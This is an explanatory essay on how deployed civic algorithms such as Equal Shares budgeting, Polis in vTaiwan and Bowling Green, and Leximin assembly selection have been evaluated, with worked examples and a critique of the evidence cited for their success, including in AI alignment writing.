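# How the success of deployed civic algorithms has been evaluated

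## Civic algorithms and the evidence that they work

A civic algorithm is a computed procedure that turns the input of many members of a public into a collective decision, or that selects who takes part in making one. City governments, organisers of citizens' assemblies and online platforms all run such procedures, and they come in several kinds:

- In budget voting, residents vote on which projects a city should pay for, and a formula turns the ballots into a list of winners.
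- In assembly selection, a program draws the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery from a pool of volunteers, usually under demographic quotas. The general name for choosing people by lottery is sortition.
- In opinion mapping, participants agree or disagree with one another's short statements, and software such as Polis groups the people who answer alike and finds statements that several groups support.
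- In note rating, users of a social network write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and the platform displays the notes that win support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, on the network X (formerly Twitter), works this way. A rule with this preference for cross-camp support is a bridging rule.

Except for the lotteries, each of these depends on an aggregation rule, which turns individual votes, ratings or rankings into one outcome. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, and computational social choice is the branch that treats them as algorithms.

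People who train AI systems have recently also become interested in whether civic algorithms work. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that when the people comparing outputs hold conflicting views, fitting one score to all their answers is a form of preference aggregation, whether or not anyone intended it. They argue mostly from theorems.

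Others point to systems in use. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests the selection of citizens' assemblies as a model for choosing who gives the feedback. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public input, listed Community Notes and Polis among its inspirations. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) cites the "alignment assemblies" of the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input to AI, as a practical test of collective governance. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that "practical efficacy has been demonstrated across multiple scales". One of its two examples is the OpenAI programme, and the evidence offered is that it funded ten teams across 12 countries,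 which does not show how well any team's process worked.

Researchers who design aggregation rules are more guarded. In February, ten of them, Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Computational Social Choice* that studies which develop, deploy and evaluate mechanisms in specific real settings "remain the exception rather than the norm". They leave aside school choice and kidney exchange, where other research communities have a longer applied record. The paper began in a working group at a Dagstuhl seminar in Germany in autumn 2025, *Societal Impact of Computational Social Choice*. It does describe three success stories: a budgeting rule that a few cities have adopted, software for selecting citizens' assemblies, and the election system inside the Polkadot blockchain. For each, it mainly reports that someone adopted the method.

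### Two ways to spend one budget

The budgeting rule in the first of those stories is the Method of Equal Shares. Comparing it with the usual rule shows why "did it work?" has no single answer. Both rules are used in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on which to fund from a fixed public budget. Hundreds of cities do this, according to *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025). Many use approval ballots, on which voters mark the projects they support.

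Take a town with ten voters, a budget of 100 and three proposals.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Cost per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | voters 1–6 | 10.00 |
| B | 40 | voters 1–6 | 6.67 |
| C | 40 | voters 7–10 | 10.00 |

The greedy rule funds projects in order of total votes and skips any that no longer fit the budget. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) report in *Participatory Budgeting* that the vast majority of cities with participatory budgeting use it. In the town, A and B have six votes each and C has four. The rule funds A, which leaves 40, and then B, which leaves nothing for C. Voters 1 to 6 get everything they voted for, while voters 7 to 10 get nothing. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes this as a problem of unused votes, because once a project has enough support to win, further approvals for it have no effect. Here A and B would each have won with five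 votes, so the sixth vote for each was unused.

Equal Shares starts from the voters instead. Each one receives an equal part of the budget, and the rule may spend her part only on projects she supports. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) explains the idea as a simulation in which voters form coalitions to "buy" projects. The calculation runs in rounds:

1. Discard any project whose supporters, taken together, cannot cover its cost from what they have left.
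2. For each remaining project, find the lowest price per unit of satisfaction at which its supporters can pay for it. A supporter who is short of money pays whatever she has, and the others make up the difference.
3. Fund the project with the lowest such price, deduct the payments, and start again. Stop when no project is affordable.

A voter *i* who has bᵢ left and gets satisfaction uᵢ from a project pays min(bᵢ, α·uᵢ) toward it. For each project, the rule calculates the smallest α at which these payments add up to the project's cost, then selects the project with the lowest α.

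In the town's case, each funded project counts as one unit of satisfaction for each of its supporters, and every voter begins with 10. Project A would cost each of its supporters 10, B 6.67, and C 10. The rule funds B first because it costs the least per supporter. Voters 1 to 6 then have 3.33 left apiece, or 20 in all, which is too little to fund A at 60. The four supporters of C still have 10 each, which covers its cost of 40. The rule funds C and stops, with 80 spent and 20 unspent.

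Equal Shares typically leaves money unspent, and usually much more than in this example. On real ballots it allocates on average only 45% of the budget by itself, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), so in practice it needs a completion method. One option is to run the greedy rule on whatever remains, and another is to rerun Equal Shares with increasing notional shares until a further increase would exceed the real budget. *Streamlining Equal Shares* favours the second option, which uses only Equal Shares, on the ground that a mixture of two algorithms is harder to explain to the people concerned. Neither option changes the result in the ten-voter town. Only A is left to fund, and the remaining 20 cannot pay for it. If the notional shares were raised enough to make A affordable, the three projects would cost 140 in total, which is over budget.

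The result also depends on how the town measures satisfaction. It could count the money spent on a voter's projects instead of the number of projects. A would then give each supporter 60 units of satisfaction and B would give 40, but both would cost each supporter one sixth per unit, so they would tie. If the tie goes to A, its supporters spend their whole shares on it, C is funded next, and the town spends the full 100. If the tie goes to B, the result is the same as before. The four supporters of C get their project under either version. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a public guide with worked examples, uses the money-based version, so anyone who applies it to the town's ballots should expect the tie. "Equal Shares" is a family of rules, and two cities that both claim to use it may be using different ones.

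Outcome-fairness metrics can help assess whether the Equal Shares outcome is better. Each metric is a number computed from an outcome that measures how evenly it treats people. Faliszewski and colleagues define several, along with measures of total benefit. The results for the town, with satisfaction counted in projects, are as follows.

| | Greedy (A and B) | Equal Shares (B and C) |
|---|---|---|
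| Average number of funded projects that a voter supports | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Exclusion ratio: share of voters who support no funded project | 40% | 0% |
| Power inequality | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Voters better off than under the other rule | 6 | 4 |

For approval ballots, each funded project's cost is credited in equal parts to its supporters. Power inequality is the sum of the absolute differences between each voter's credit and an equal tenth of the budget, divided by the budget. Under the greedy rule, six voters have credits of 16.67 and four have zero. Under Equal Shares, six have 6.67 and four have 10.

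Equal Shares does clearly better than the greedy method on both fairness metrics but worse on average benefit. If the ten voters held a second vote between the two outcomes, the greedy one would win six to four. An evaluator who reports only one row of the table can therefore use accurate numbers to conclude that either method is better, depending on the row chosen.

### Five meanings of success

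If the town does switch to Equal Shares, someone may ask a few years later whether the switch was a success. That question has at least five meanings, and evidence for one is often of little use for the others.

The most modest standard of success is that the system ran and somebody with power adopted it or acted on its results. Public records can show this through counts of the cities that use a rule, the projects a council built or the laws that followed a consultation. Such a count needs to be compared with the total number of times the procedure ran, including those the authorities ignored, and with what the authorities would have done anyway. If a council had already intended to build a project, its construction does not show that the vote had any effect. Adoption also has causes other than merit. Baumeister and colleagues trace the spread of Equal Shares to Wieliczka, a small Polish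 city on the edge of Kraków, where earlier personal contacts had built trust between the city and the researchers. Even there, the city first tried the rule only in an experimental budget for ecological projects.

Participants' satisfaction is easy to measure with an exit survey. OpenAI listed it first among the metrics it suggested to grant applicants, ahead of shifts in polarisation and scalability. A high score is hard to interpret by itself. People who turn up for an assembly or a budget vote may well already like such processes, and the average can be decent even when four in ten voters are furious. The score needs to be compared with those of similar people who answered the same questions after a different procedure, and the comparison is far stronger if participants were randomly assigned to the procedures.

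Collective decisions exist because people disagree, so it matters whether those who lose, like the four furious voters, will accept the result. Researchers study this as perceived legitimacy, which is how far people say they accept a decision and the way it was made. Measuring it requires a survey that records which projects each respondent voted for and asks for their view after the results are out, and preferably beforehand as well. Comparing losers under one rule with losers under another is more useful than comparing losers with winners, which mostly shows that people like winning. But the rule changes who the losers are. Under greedy, voters 7 to 10 lose everything. Under Equal Shares, they lose nothing, while voters 1 to 6 lose A and keep B. A study that compares losers across the two rules is therefore comparing different people with different losses, unless it assigns the rule at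 random and follows everyone, or tracks the same group of supporters under both rules.

Legitimacy is a decision's claim to be accepted, and political scientists divide it by the source of that claim. Input legitimacy comes from the affected people having had a say in the decision, throughput legitimacy from an open, fair and competent process between their say and the final decision, and output legitimacy from results that serve those people well. Someone on the losing side might grant the first two and still deny the third, so a survey with one question on "acceptance" can't separate the three.

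Of the different senses of success, computer scientists are best equipped to study fairness by a stated metric. Their main tool is the recount, which applies a different aggregation rule to ballots already cast and compares the outcomes. Faliszewski and colleagues published a library of ballots from more than 650 elections, most of them Polish, that makes such recounts easy. The comparison is clean because only the rule changes, while the voters, projects and money stay the same. Citizens' assemblies have no ballots, so researchers instead compute how evenly different lotteries spread the chance of selection among the volunteers.

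A recount of old ballots can't show how a new rule would change people's behavior. Residents who know that small groups can win may propose different projects, and voters may mark their ballots differently. The same data offer some support for this concern. Faliszewski and colleagues compared the projects on offer in different cities and inferred that ballots allowing only one choice discourage small, cheap proposals. If the ballot format can affect what people propose, the aggregation rule plausibly can too. The choice of metric also matters, as the ten-voter table shows.

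Finally, success may mean that the decisions improved people's lives. Showing this requires data beyond the ballots. Evaluators would have to measure services, incomes, health or whatever else the projects were meant to improve, among residents generally, including non-voters, some time after the money was paid out. They would also need a controlled comparison, in which otherwise similar people or places get different procedures, ideally by random assignment. Without one, a council keen enough to try a new voting rule probably also does other things well, and those could explain its residents' better fortunes. Such studies are expensive because they must compare whole places, and a survey of ten thousand voters in one city still covers only one place.

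Even a rule that is much fairer by every metric may have effects on daily life too small to detect. Polish law requires major cities to allocate at least 0.5% of their annual budgets through participatory budgeting. In a city that allocates only the minimum, changing the aggregation rule does not affect the other 99.5% of the budget.

### Proposed criteria for judging deployments

Baumeister and colleagues suggest how the field should assess applied work. They wrote their criteria for the reviewers of academic papers, who tend to prize new theorems, and list eight points:

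- how faithfully the model captures the application, with little weight on elegance
- where earlier literature helped and where it failed
- an empirical assessment in a realistic setting
- new data sets
- openness about the design choices made along the way
- reproducibility, as far as contracts and circumstances permit
- an account of how partners outside academia shaped the system
- an account of the deployment itself, such as the interface and its fit with existing procedures

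They do not expect every paper to meet all eight.

Of these, only the empirical assessment bears directly on whether a system worked. For that assessment, researchers should choose meaningful metrics and explain them, even where the metrics contradict the properties that theorists value, and comparisons with a baseline such as the existing procedure are considered valuable. Recounting the votes under the greedy rule and comparing the results easily meets this standard, but so would a study with no random assignment, no survey of the losing side and no measure of what the projects did for anybody. The standard is reasonable if the aim is to get applied papers published at all, but it is too low for a reader who wants to cite a deployment as proof that a method works.

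One obstacle the ten researchers describe is that conventional academic review undervalues negative and mixed results. If so, failed or disappointing deployments are less likely to be published than good ones, and the published cases will look better than the full set. The researchers also advise colleagues to begin with small, local problems and to build on personal connections, as happened in Wieliczka. This is sensible advice for getting a rule adopted, but it means that the first trials take place where officials are friendliest to the researchers and the stakes are lowest, so the results may not carry over to a large city with a hostile council.

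None of the eight criteria concerns who evaluates an algorithm, and in a field this small the evaluators are often its designers. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron, who introduced Equal Shares in 2020, are also among the researchers who recounted ballots and found it fairer than the greedy rule. The ballots and code are public, so a sceptic can at least repeat the calculation or use a different metric.

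## vTaiwan and Polis: counting the government decisions that followed

The figure widely cited in vTaiwan's favour, that about 80% of its cases led to government action, comes from the people who ran it. vTaiwan is a process for consulting the public about new regulation, mostly of digital technology. It grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister, then took a prototype to a hackathon held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers and activists who helped turn it into a working system.

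vTaiwan's organisers divide the process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Someone brings an issue, and volunteers explain it in plain language. The public then gives its opinions online, often through Polis. The points of agreement help set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting between officials, companies and other affected people. The government then drafts a rule or decides that it doesn't need one. Polis shows the people in the meeting where the online participants agree, but it has no power to decide anything.

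### How Polis scores a statement

Participants in a Polis conversation see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's. The software's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what happens to the votes:

1. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree is +1, a disagree −1 and a pass 0.
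2. It drops participants who voted fewer than seven times, a threshold the developers call "somewhat arbitrary", and fills the remaining gaps with the average vote on the statement in question.
3. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which the rows of a table differ most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together.
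4. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two, three, four or five groups, whichever number separates them most cleanly.

Polis then estimates, for each group, the probability that a member agrees with a given statement. The estimate is (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), where votes include passes, so it starts at one half before anybody has voted. Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's group-aware consensus score, which other users of Polis call group-informed consensus.

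Suppose a conversation has one group of 50 people and one of 10, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agrees in the group of 50 | Agrees in the group of 10 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 8 | 80% | 41/52 × 9/12 = 0.59 |
| Y | 50 | 3 | 88% | 51/52 × 4/12 = 0.33 |

Y would beat X in an ordinary poll, but Polis ranks X first because most of the small group rejects or passes on Y. Polis and Community Notes both use bridging rules, though with different mathematics.

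The small group does not have a veto. If all 50 members of the large group and 7 of the 10 in the small one agreed with a third statement, it would score 0.65 and overtake X, even though X has more support in the small group. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If it split the 50 people into two groups of 25, with 20 in each agreeing with X, the score for X would fall from 0.59 to 0.45 without anyone changing a vote. Scores from different conversations are therefore not directly comparable.

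### Where the 80% comes from

g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), an organisers' draft from March 2018, states that 26 cases had gone through the process by the end of February and that 80% of them, or about 21, had led to "some decisive government action". The draft does not define decisive action, and it describes only three of the cases: Uber, a law allowing supervised experiments in financial technology, and the sharing of intimate images without consent. For the third, it mentions a Polis survey in June and July 2017 but no government action.

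The wording then became stronger. In January 2020 two researchers from the GovLab, an institute that studies public participation, interviewed Audrey Tang, who was then Taiwan's digital minister and had worked on vTaiwan from early on. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2020), they told Tang that they "regularly cite the statistic of 26 pieces of legislation" and asked if it was still right. In the 2018 draft, 26 was the number of cases discussed. Tang answered that the number had not changed, though parliament had since passed a few of the drafts, and left the description as it was. (Tang also sat on the GovLab's international advisory board.)

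In the same conversation, Tang described a consultation on cyberbullying in which everybody decided that no new law was needed. That may have been a very good result, but it would count as a failure if success were measured by the number of laws passed, and it might or might not count as a success if the measure were "decisive government action".

A later version of the figure appears in *Plurality*, a book that Tang co-wrote. Its chapter *The Life of a Digital Democracy* gives 28 issues, 80% of which "led to legislative action". The percentage is the same as in 2018, but the number of cases is higher and the outcome is narrower, since a government can act without legislating. None of these accounts lists the cases included in the 80%. *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues), an academic description of the process, was also written by organisers, including Tang.

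Unlike many success stories, the figure does at least give the total number of cases. The organisers admit that about a fifth of them led to no government decision. An outsider with a public list of all 28 could check each one in an afternoon or two.

### From the Uber votes to the regulation

Admirers of vTaiwan cite the 2015 Uber consultation more than any other case. The question was whether UberX, which let people without a taxi licence carry paying passengers, had to follow the same laws as taxi companies. A moderator entered the first ten statements on 30 June, and official voting ran from 15 July to mid-August.

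Sources disagree even on how many people took part. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng, who had the voting data, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. Small and colleagues give close to 2,000 participants, of whom 1,238 remained after the software dropped those who had cast too few votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000, and the organisers' 2018 draft gives more than 4,000. The larger numbers may include people who opened the page but never voted.

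Polis divided the participants into a group for Uber and a group against it. Both groups wanted liability insurance for drivers, fair regulation and better taxis. These points went to a live-streamed meeting on 27 August. The organisers report that Uber accepted them and that the administration pledged to write all of them into a new regulation. Moats and Tseng, who have no stake in vTaiwan's reputation, confirm that the Ministry of Transportation revised several clauses in the relevant regulations and acts.

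The conflict continued regardless. Parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later through licensed car-rental companies, and in 2019 the ministry tightened the rules for those companies as well. That May, an article in the Taipei Times (2019) called it "hardly surprising" that Uber drivers were protesting in the streets, and blamed half a century of governments without a clear taxi policy.

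The case is decent evidence that officials acted on a Polis result, but poor evidence that the result settled the dispute. A fuller evaluation would match each point of agreement with the clause that implemented it and check whether that clause remained in force through 2017 and 2019.

### Would the government have acted anyway?

To interpret the 80%, one would need to know how often the government acts on similar issues that never go through vTaiwan. The organisers offer no such comparison, and it is badly needed because the government influences which issues enter the process. According to Participedia, a public database of participation projects, the process goes ahead only if the government supports taking up the issue, often through a sponsoring ministry. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, likewise notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan. If ministries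 mostly send in problems they already intend to solve, a high rate of action is weak evidence that the process influenced their decisions.

The topics were not typical either. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, writes in *vTaiwan* that the organisers strategically chose issues with an online component. Tang told the GovLab that the process works best when ministers and members of parliament know little about a topic, which usually also means they have no fixed position to defend. Someone using Polis for pensions or relations with China could not assume that government decisions would follow in anything like 80% of cases.

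One reasonable reply is that the chosen issues had stalled in the ordinary legislative process, according to the same Computational Democracy Project page. If so, the usual rate of action on them was low, and action on 21 of 26 is impressive. A record of how long each issue had been stuck would strengthen this argument, because governments sometimes return to a stalled issue for reasons of their own.

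Critics also point out that nothing obliges the government to follow the results. When a questioner asked about such an obligation, g0v volunteers answered, "Officially we have no propositions." Tang defended this as deliberate, since the organisers did not want to compete with elected representatives. Officials attend because a minister calls them in. A bill that would have required the cabinet to respond failed to pass. Tang attributed this to a technicality, saying the bill's wording was out of date because both main presidential candidates had promised a separate digital ministry.

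Tang responded to the worry that a minister might lose interest in vTaiwan by arguing that political pressure would keep it going. For five months in 2016 the project had no minister behind it, and members of parliament pressed the premier to continue it, partly because opposition parties gain from open government.

The 80% figure is ambiguous because ministers had no obligation to act on a consultation. Those who did act may have found it persuasive, but they were also free to adopt only the points they liked, and a case counts as a success either way.

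The last objection is that vTaiwan has largely stopped producing cases. The count reached 26 by February 2018, after little more than three years. It was still 26 in January 2020 and had risen only to 28 in a March 2024 draft of the *Plurality* chapter. The chapter acknowledges a "relative decline" and attributes it to the effort involved, the narrow range of topics and the government's freedom not to respond.

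vTaiwan volunteers who came across that passage discussed in the g0v (2024) chat whether to ask for a change. One suggested saying that vTaiwan had evolved into Join, the government's own participation platform, where officials must answer proposals that gain enough support. Another doubted this, remembering that the two had started at almost the same time and that Join resembled existing petition sites. Nobody in the discussion questioned the 80% figure. The notes for the community's online meeting a week earlier, on 6 March, list four participants.

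Tang had made the Join argument more fully in 2020. By then a network of civil servants trained in a similar method had handled 60 cases, about two a month, and Join had more than 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million. In this view, vTaiwan was a research arm whose successful ideas moved into government, so its own case count understates its effect. That could well be true of consultation in general, but the argument is weaker for Polis because Join uses it only some of the time.

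### Bowling Green, 2025

People in Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, used Polis for a far larger conversation. According to Apolitical, from 14 February to 17 March 2025 anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could say on a website what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. People posted ideas and voted on them through Polis. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw that runs on the Gemini AI model, then grouped the ideas by theme and summarised where people agreed and disagreed on each theme.

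Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas, nearly 8,000 residents and more than a million votes in Bowling Green, and calls the exercise the largest town hall in US history. These figures measure the volume of participation. With so many ideas to consider, the average participant cast about 125 votes and so voted on roughly 3% of the ideas, compared with about 14% in the Uber consultation. Polis fills in missing votes with averages, so its map of opinion in Bowling Green would have been based mostly on these averages rather than on actual votes.

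The only published measure of satisfaction comes from Google Cloud, which sells the technology. Its *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of the residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. This is a prediction, and it concerns the report more than the voting. In the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, says he was struck by the agreement on large projects and cites reuse of the riverfront, which received over 80% positive feedback.

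It is too early to count decisions in Warren County. Its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (April 2026) describes an initiative in which community leaders identify shared priorities and recommend projects, so a popular idea must go through several steps before it receives funding.

An older consultation in the same city would be easier to check. In 2018, about 2,000 of its 65,000 residents used Polis to find local issues they agreed on, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* says they used the results to hold officials to account. Eight years later, someone could see which of those issues the city acted on.

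### Common ground or agreeable wording

Even a complete record of adopted policies would not show whether Polis had found real agreement. In the Uber data, Small and colleagues noticed that the two groups disagreed on several topics under one wording and agreed under another. Opponents of Uber mostly rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated and whether its drivers were safer, but agreed that regulation should be fair and that safety mattered.

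The developers present this as an advantage over a fixed questionnaire, which might have missed the agreement. But in each pair, the version people agreed on is also the vaguer one. Hardly anyone opposes fairness or safety, and a ministry cannot write a rule from them. Liability insurance, however, is a specific duty that costs somebody money, and both sides wanted it, so that result looks like common ground. Even so, the moderator had included insurance for Uber drivers among the ten statements entered before voting opened, so the participants endorsed the idea but did not raise it first.

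Moats and Tseng examined the organisers' influence more closely. They used data from a Polis data scientist to reconstruct the groups for each day of the consultation, and read the statements in order. The opening question invited a yes-or-no answer. The software found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Statements that simply praised or attacked Uber became common slightly after the number of groups fell to two. The moderator deleted some statements and reworded others. Several of the deleted statements attacked the government for allowing an illegal business to operate, but the moderator may have deleted them because of their length.

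They suspect that showing people two distinct camps deepened the division between them when opinions really lay on a spectrum, but they can't tell whether the display changed the statements or the statements reflected a split that was already forming. Their own maps use only agree votes, which could make the groups look closer than they were. The developers conceded in 2021 that no study had measured how the display affects participants. A simple test would be to show the display to a random half of participants.

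Polis has since started showing some statements more often than others, partly based on their support, which makes the order of statements matter more. If two otherwise similar statements have 20 votes each, one with 16 agrees and the other with 8, the published formula makes participants about 3.6 times as likely to see the more popular one next. An unpopular statement therefore gets fewer chances to recover from a bad start, and participants see statements that are more popular on average than the full set submitted, though the weighting doesn't directly change anyone's opinion.

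High scores are also common, at least on some subjects. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used Polis to write principles for a language model, and the median score across 275 statements was 0.70. A score of 0.7 is typical in such a conversation, so an organiser who reports one should also report the distribution.

Participants in Polis also vote on each statement separately. Residents can agree to a new riverfront, better schools and lower taxes without choosing among them. The highest-scoring statements may therefore form a programme that no group would accept as a whole. Budget voting, by contrast, makes projects compete for money. The developers accept that Polis is weak at setting priorities and have considered letting people mark the statements that matter to them.

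Finally, agreement across groups covers only the groups that took part. The g0v volunteers say that most vTaiwan participants are university students or graduates, and participants in Bowling Green were self-selected. We the People, a national project inspired by the Bowling Green consultation, tried to avoid this by choosing participants at random. PBS reports that it had about 2,500 participants, drawn from every congressional district and balanced by age, gender, race, party and education.

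## Citizens' assembly selection: measuring fairness in the chances of being chosen

Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline, so sending invitations at random does not remove self-selection. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2 to 5% accept. Organisers therefore choose the members in two stages. They first invite a large random sample of residents, often thousands, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. An algorithm then draws the panel, the group that will meet, from this pool.

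The pool of volunteers usually contains too many people from some groups, such as college graduates, so organisers set quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women and also have to meet limits on age, education and region. Finding even one panel that meets several quotas at once is computationally hard. Older programs filled the seats one by one, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. They usually found a valid panel, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

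### Raising the lowest chance

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) presents Leximin, an algorithm designed to control volunteers' chances of being chosen. Leximin first constructs a lottery, which is a list of valid panels with a probability attached to each, and then draws one panel. A volunteer's selection probability is the combined probability of the panels that include them. Leximin chooses the lottery that makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible. If several lotteries tie, it chooses the one with the highest second-lowest probability, and so on. A simpler objective, maximin, considers only the lowest probability, so it may leave other volunteers with lower probabilities than they could have had.

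Suppose ten people volunteer, eight from group X and two from group Y, and the panel needs two members from each group. Both Y members are certain of a seat. The eight X members share the other two seats, so their probabilities of selection average 0.25, and no method can give all of them more than that. Leximin gives each of them exactly 0.25. A method that gave the X seats to the first two X members to sign up would also meet the quotas, but the other six would have no chance of selection.

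This small case has 28 valid panels, one for each pair of X members. Leximin needs only four of them: it can split the X members into four fixed pairs and give each pair a probability of one quarter. Real pools have far too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm builds a short list, a technique called column generation:

1. Start with a few valid panels and calculate the fairest lottery over them.
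2. Search for the valid panel that would improve fairness most if added to the list.
3. Add it and recalculate. Stop when the most promising panel is already on the list.

The final lottery is provably as fair as any lottery over all valid panels, including those the algorithm never constructed. The calculation took between one second and 67 minutes on a 2017 laptop for the pools in the paper.

### Ten real pools

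Those pools came from ten assemblies run by six organisations in Europe and North America. The researchers compared Leximin with Legacy, the algorithm used until then by the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits assemblies. Legacy doesn't explicitly calculate each volunteer's probability of being chosen. To estimate the lowest probability, the researchers ran Legacy 10,000 times on each pool, identified the volunteer it chose least often, and counted how often it chose that person in another 10,000 runs.

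| Organiser of the pool | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (a) | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation (b) | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| Sortition Foundation (c) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (d) | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | at most 0.11% | 4.7% |
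| Sortition Foundation (e) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |

The Legacy figures are upper bounds with 99% confidence. By the paper's formula, a bound of 0.03% means the volunteer appeared on none of the second set of 10,000 panels. Legacy gave everyone a reasonable chance only in the MASS LBP pool, where the quotas were loose.

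In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of being chosen under Legacy than the lowest chance anyone had under Leximin. The volunteers with the lowest chances under Legacy tended to have several overrepresented characteristics. A typical example would be a graduate from an overrepresented age group and region.

This test favours Leximin, which was built to maximise the number in the last column, the lowest chance of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) acknowledge in *Maximally Random Sortition* that no algorithm can do better on that measure, so Legacy could not have beaten Leximin. The result is still informative because the size of the gap was not certain in advance. A gap between 4.7% and practically zero justifies new software, while one between 20.0% and 14.9% hardly would.

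The 2021 paper also reports the geometric mean of the probabilities and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same chance. Leximin does not directly optimise either measure, but it did better on both in all ten pools. Outside the MASS LBP pool, it lowered the Gini coefficient by 5 to 16 percentage points, with a median of 12. These results are better evidence of fairness than the lowest probability, but they are not fully independent of it, because both measures tend to improve when the lowest probabilities rise.

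An outsider can check the method more easily than the results. The software is open source, but the pools contain personal details and, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, are not publicly available. Researchers can request nine of the ten pools from Gölz, and most of the organisations that supplied them must approve any publication of results based on their data. One of the 2021 paper's five authors, Brett Hennig, worked at the Sortition Foundation, which supplied half of the pools and had adopted the algorithm.

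### Where organisers use it

By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had selected more than 40 panels with Leximin. Flanigan and Gölz's team made the algorithm available on Panelot, a website where organisers can run it without installing anything. They also list users in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium. In 2026, de Azevedo and Gölz described Leximin and related algorithms as widely used.

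In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) mention Germany's national assembly on nutrition as a prominent example of a citizens' assembly, but they do not say which algorithm chose its members. This mention alone is therefore not enough to include it in a count of assemblies that used Leximin.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) also used leximin in AI training, to draw a US panel of 145 raters from a larger group whose preferences were already on file, with quotas on seven attributes. The panel met every quota, which confirms that the selection step worked as intended but doesn't show whether a model trained on those preferences is any better.

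### Transparency and misreporting

Researchers soon had other goals for a lottery besides raising the lowest chance of selection, including letting the public see that it is random. For an assembly in Michigan, the designers of Leximin helped the organiser, of by for*, turn its lottery into a list of 1,000 equally likely panels, some of them repeated, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits live. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that her chance was 4.7%. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) developed this approach further, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) combined it with a defence against lying.

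Volunteers usually report their own characteristics, so they can lie to improve their chances. If one X member in the ten-person example claims to be a Y, the pool appears to have seven Xs and three Ys. The three apparent Ys now share two seats, and the liar's chance of selection rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The quotas create this incentive, and lying helps under any algorithm that treats the three apparent Ys alike. Leximin can make the problem worse when there are several quota categories. Because it raises the lowest probabilities without regard to the highest, a volunteer who guesses which rare profile is needed can claim to have it and be certain of selection.

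The opposite objective, Minimax, makes the highest probability as low as possible. It resists this kind of lying well, but it often leaves many people with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its standard form minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

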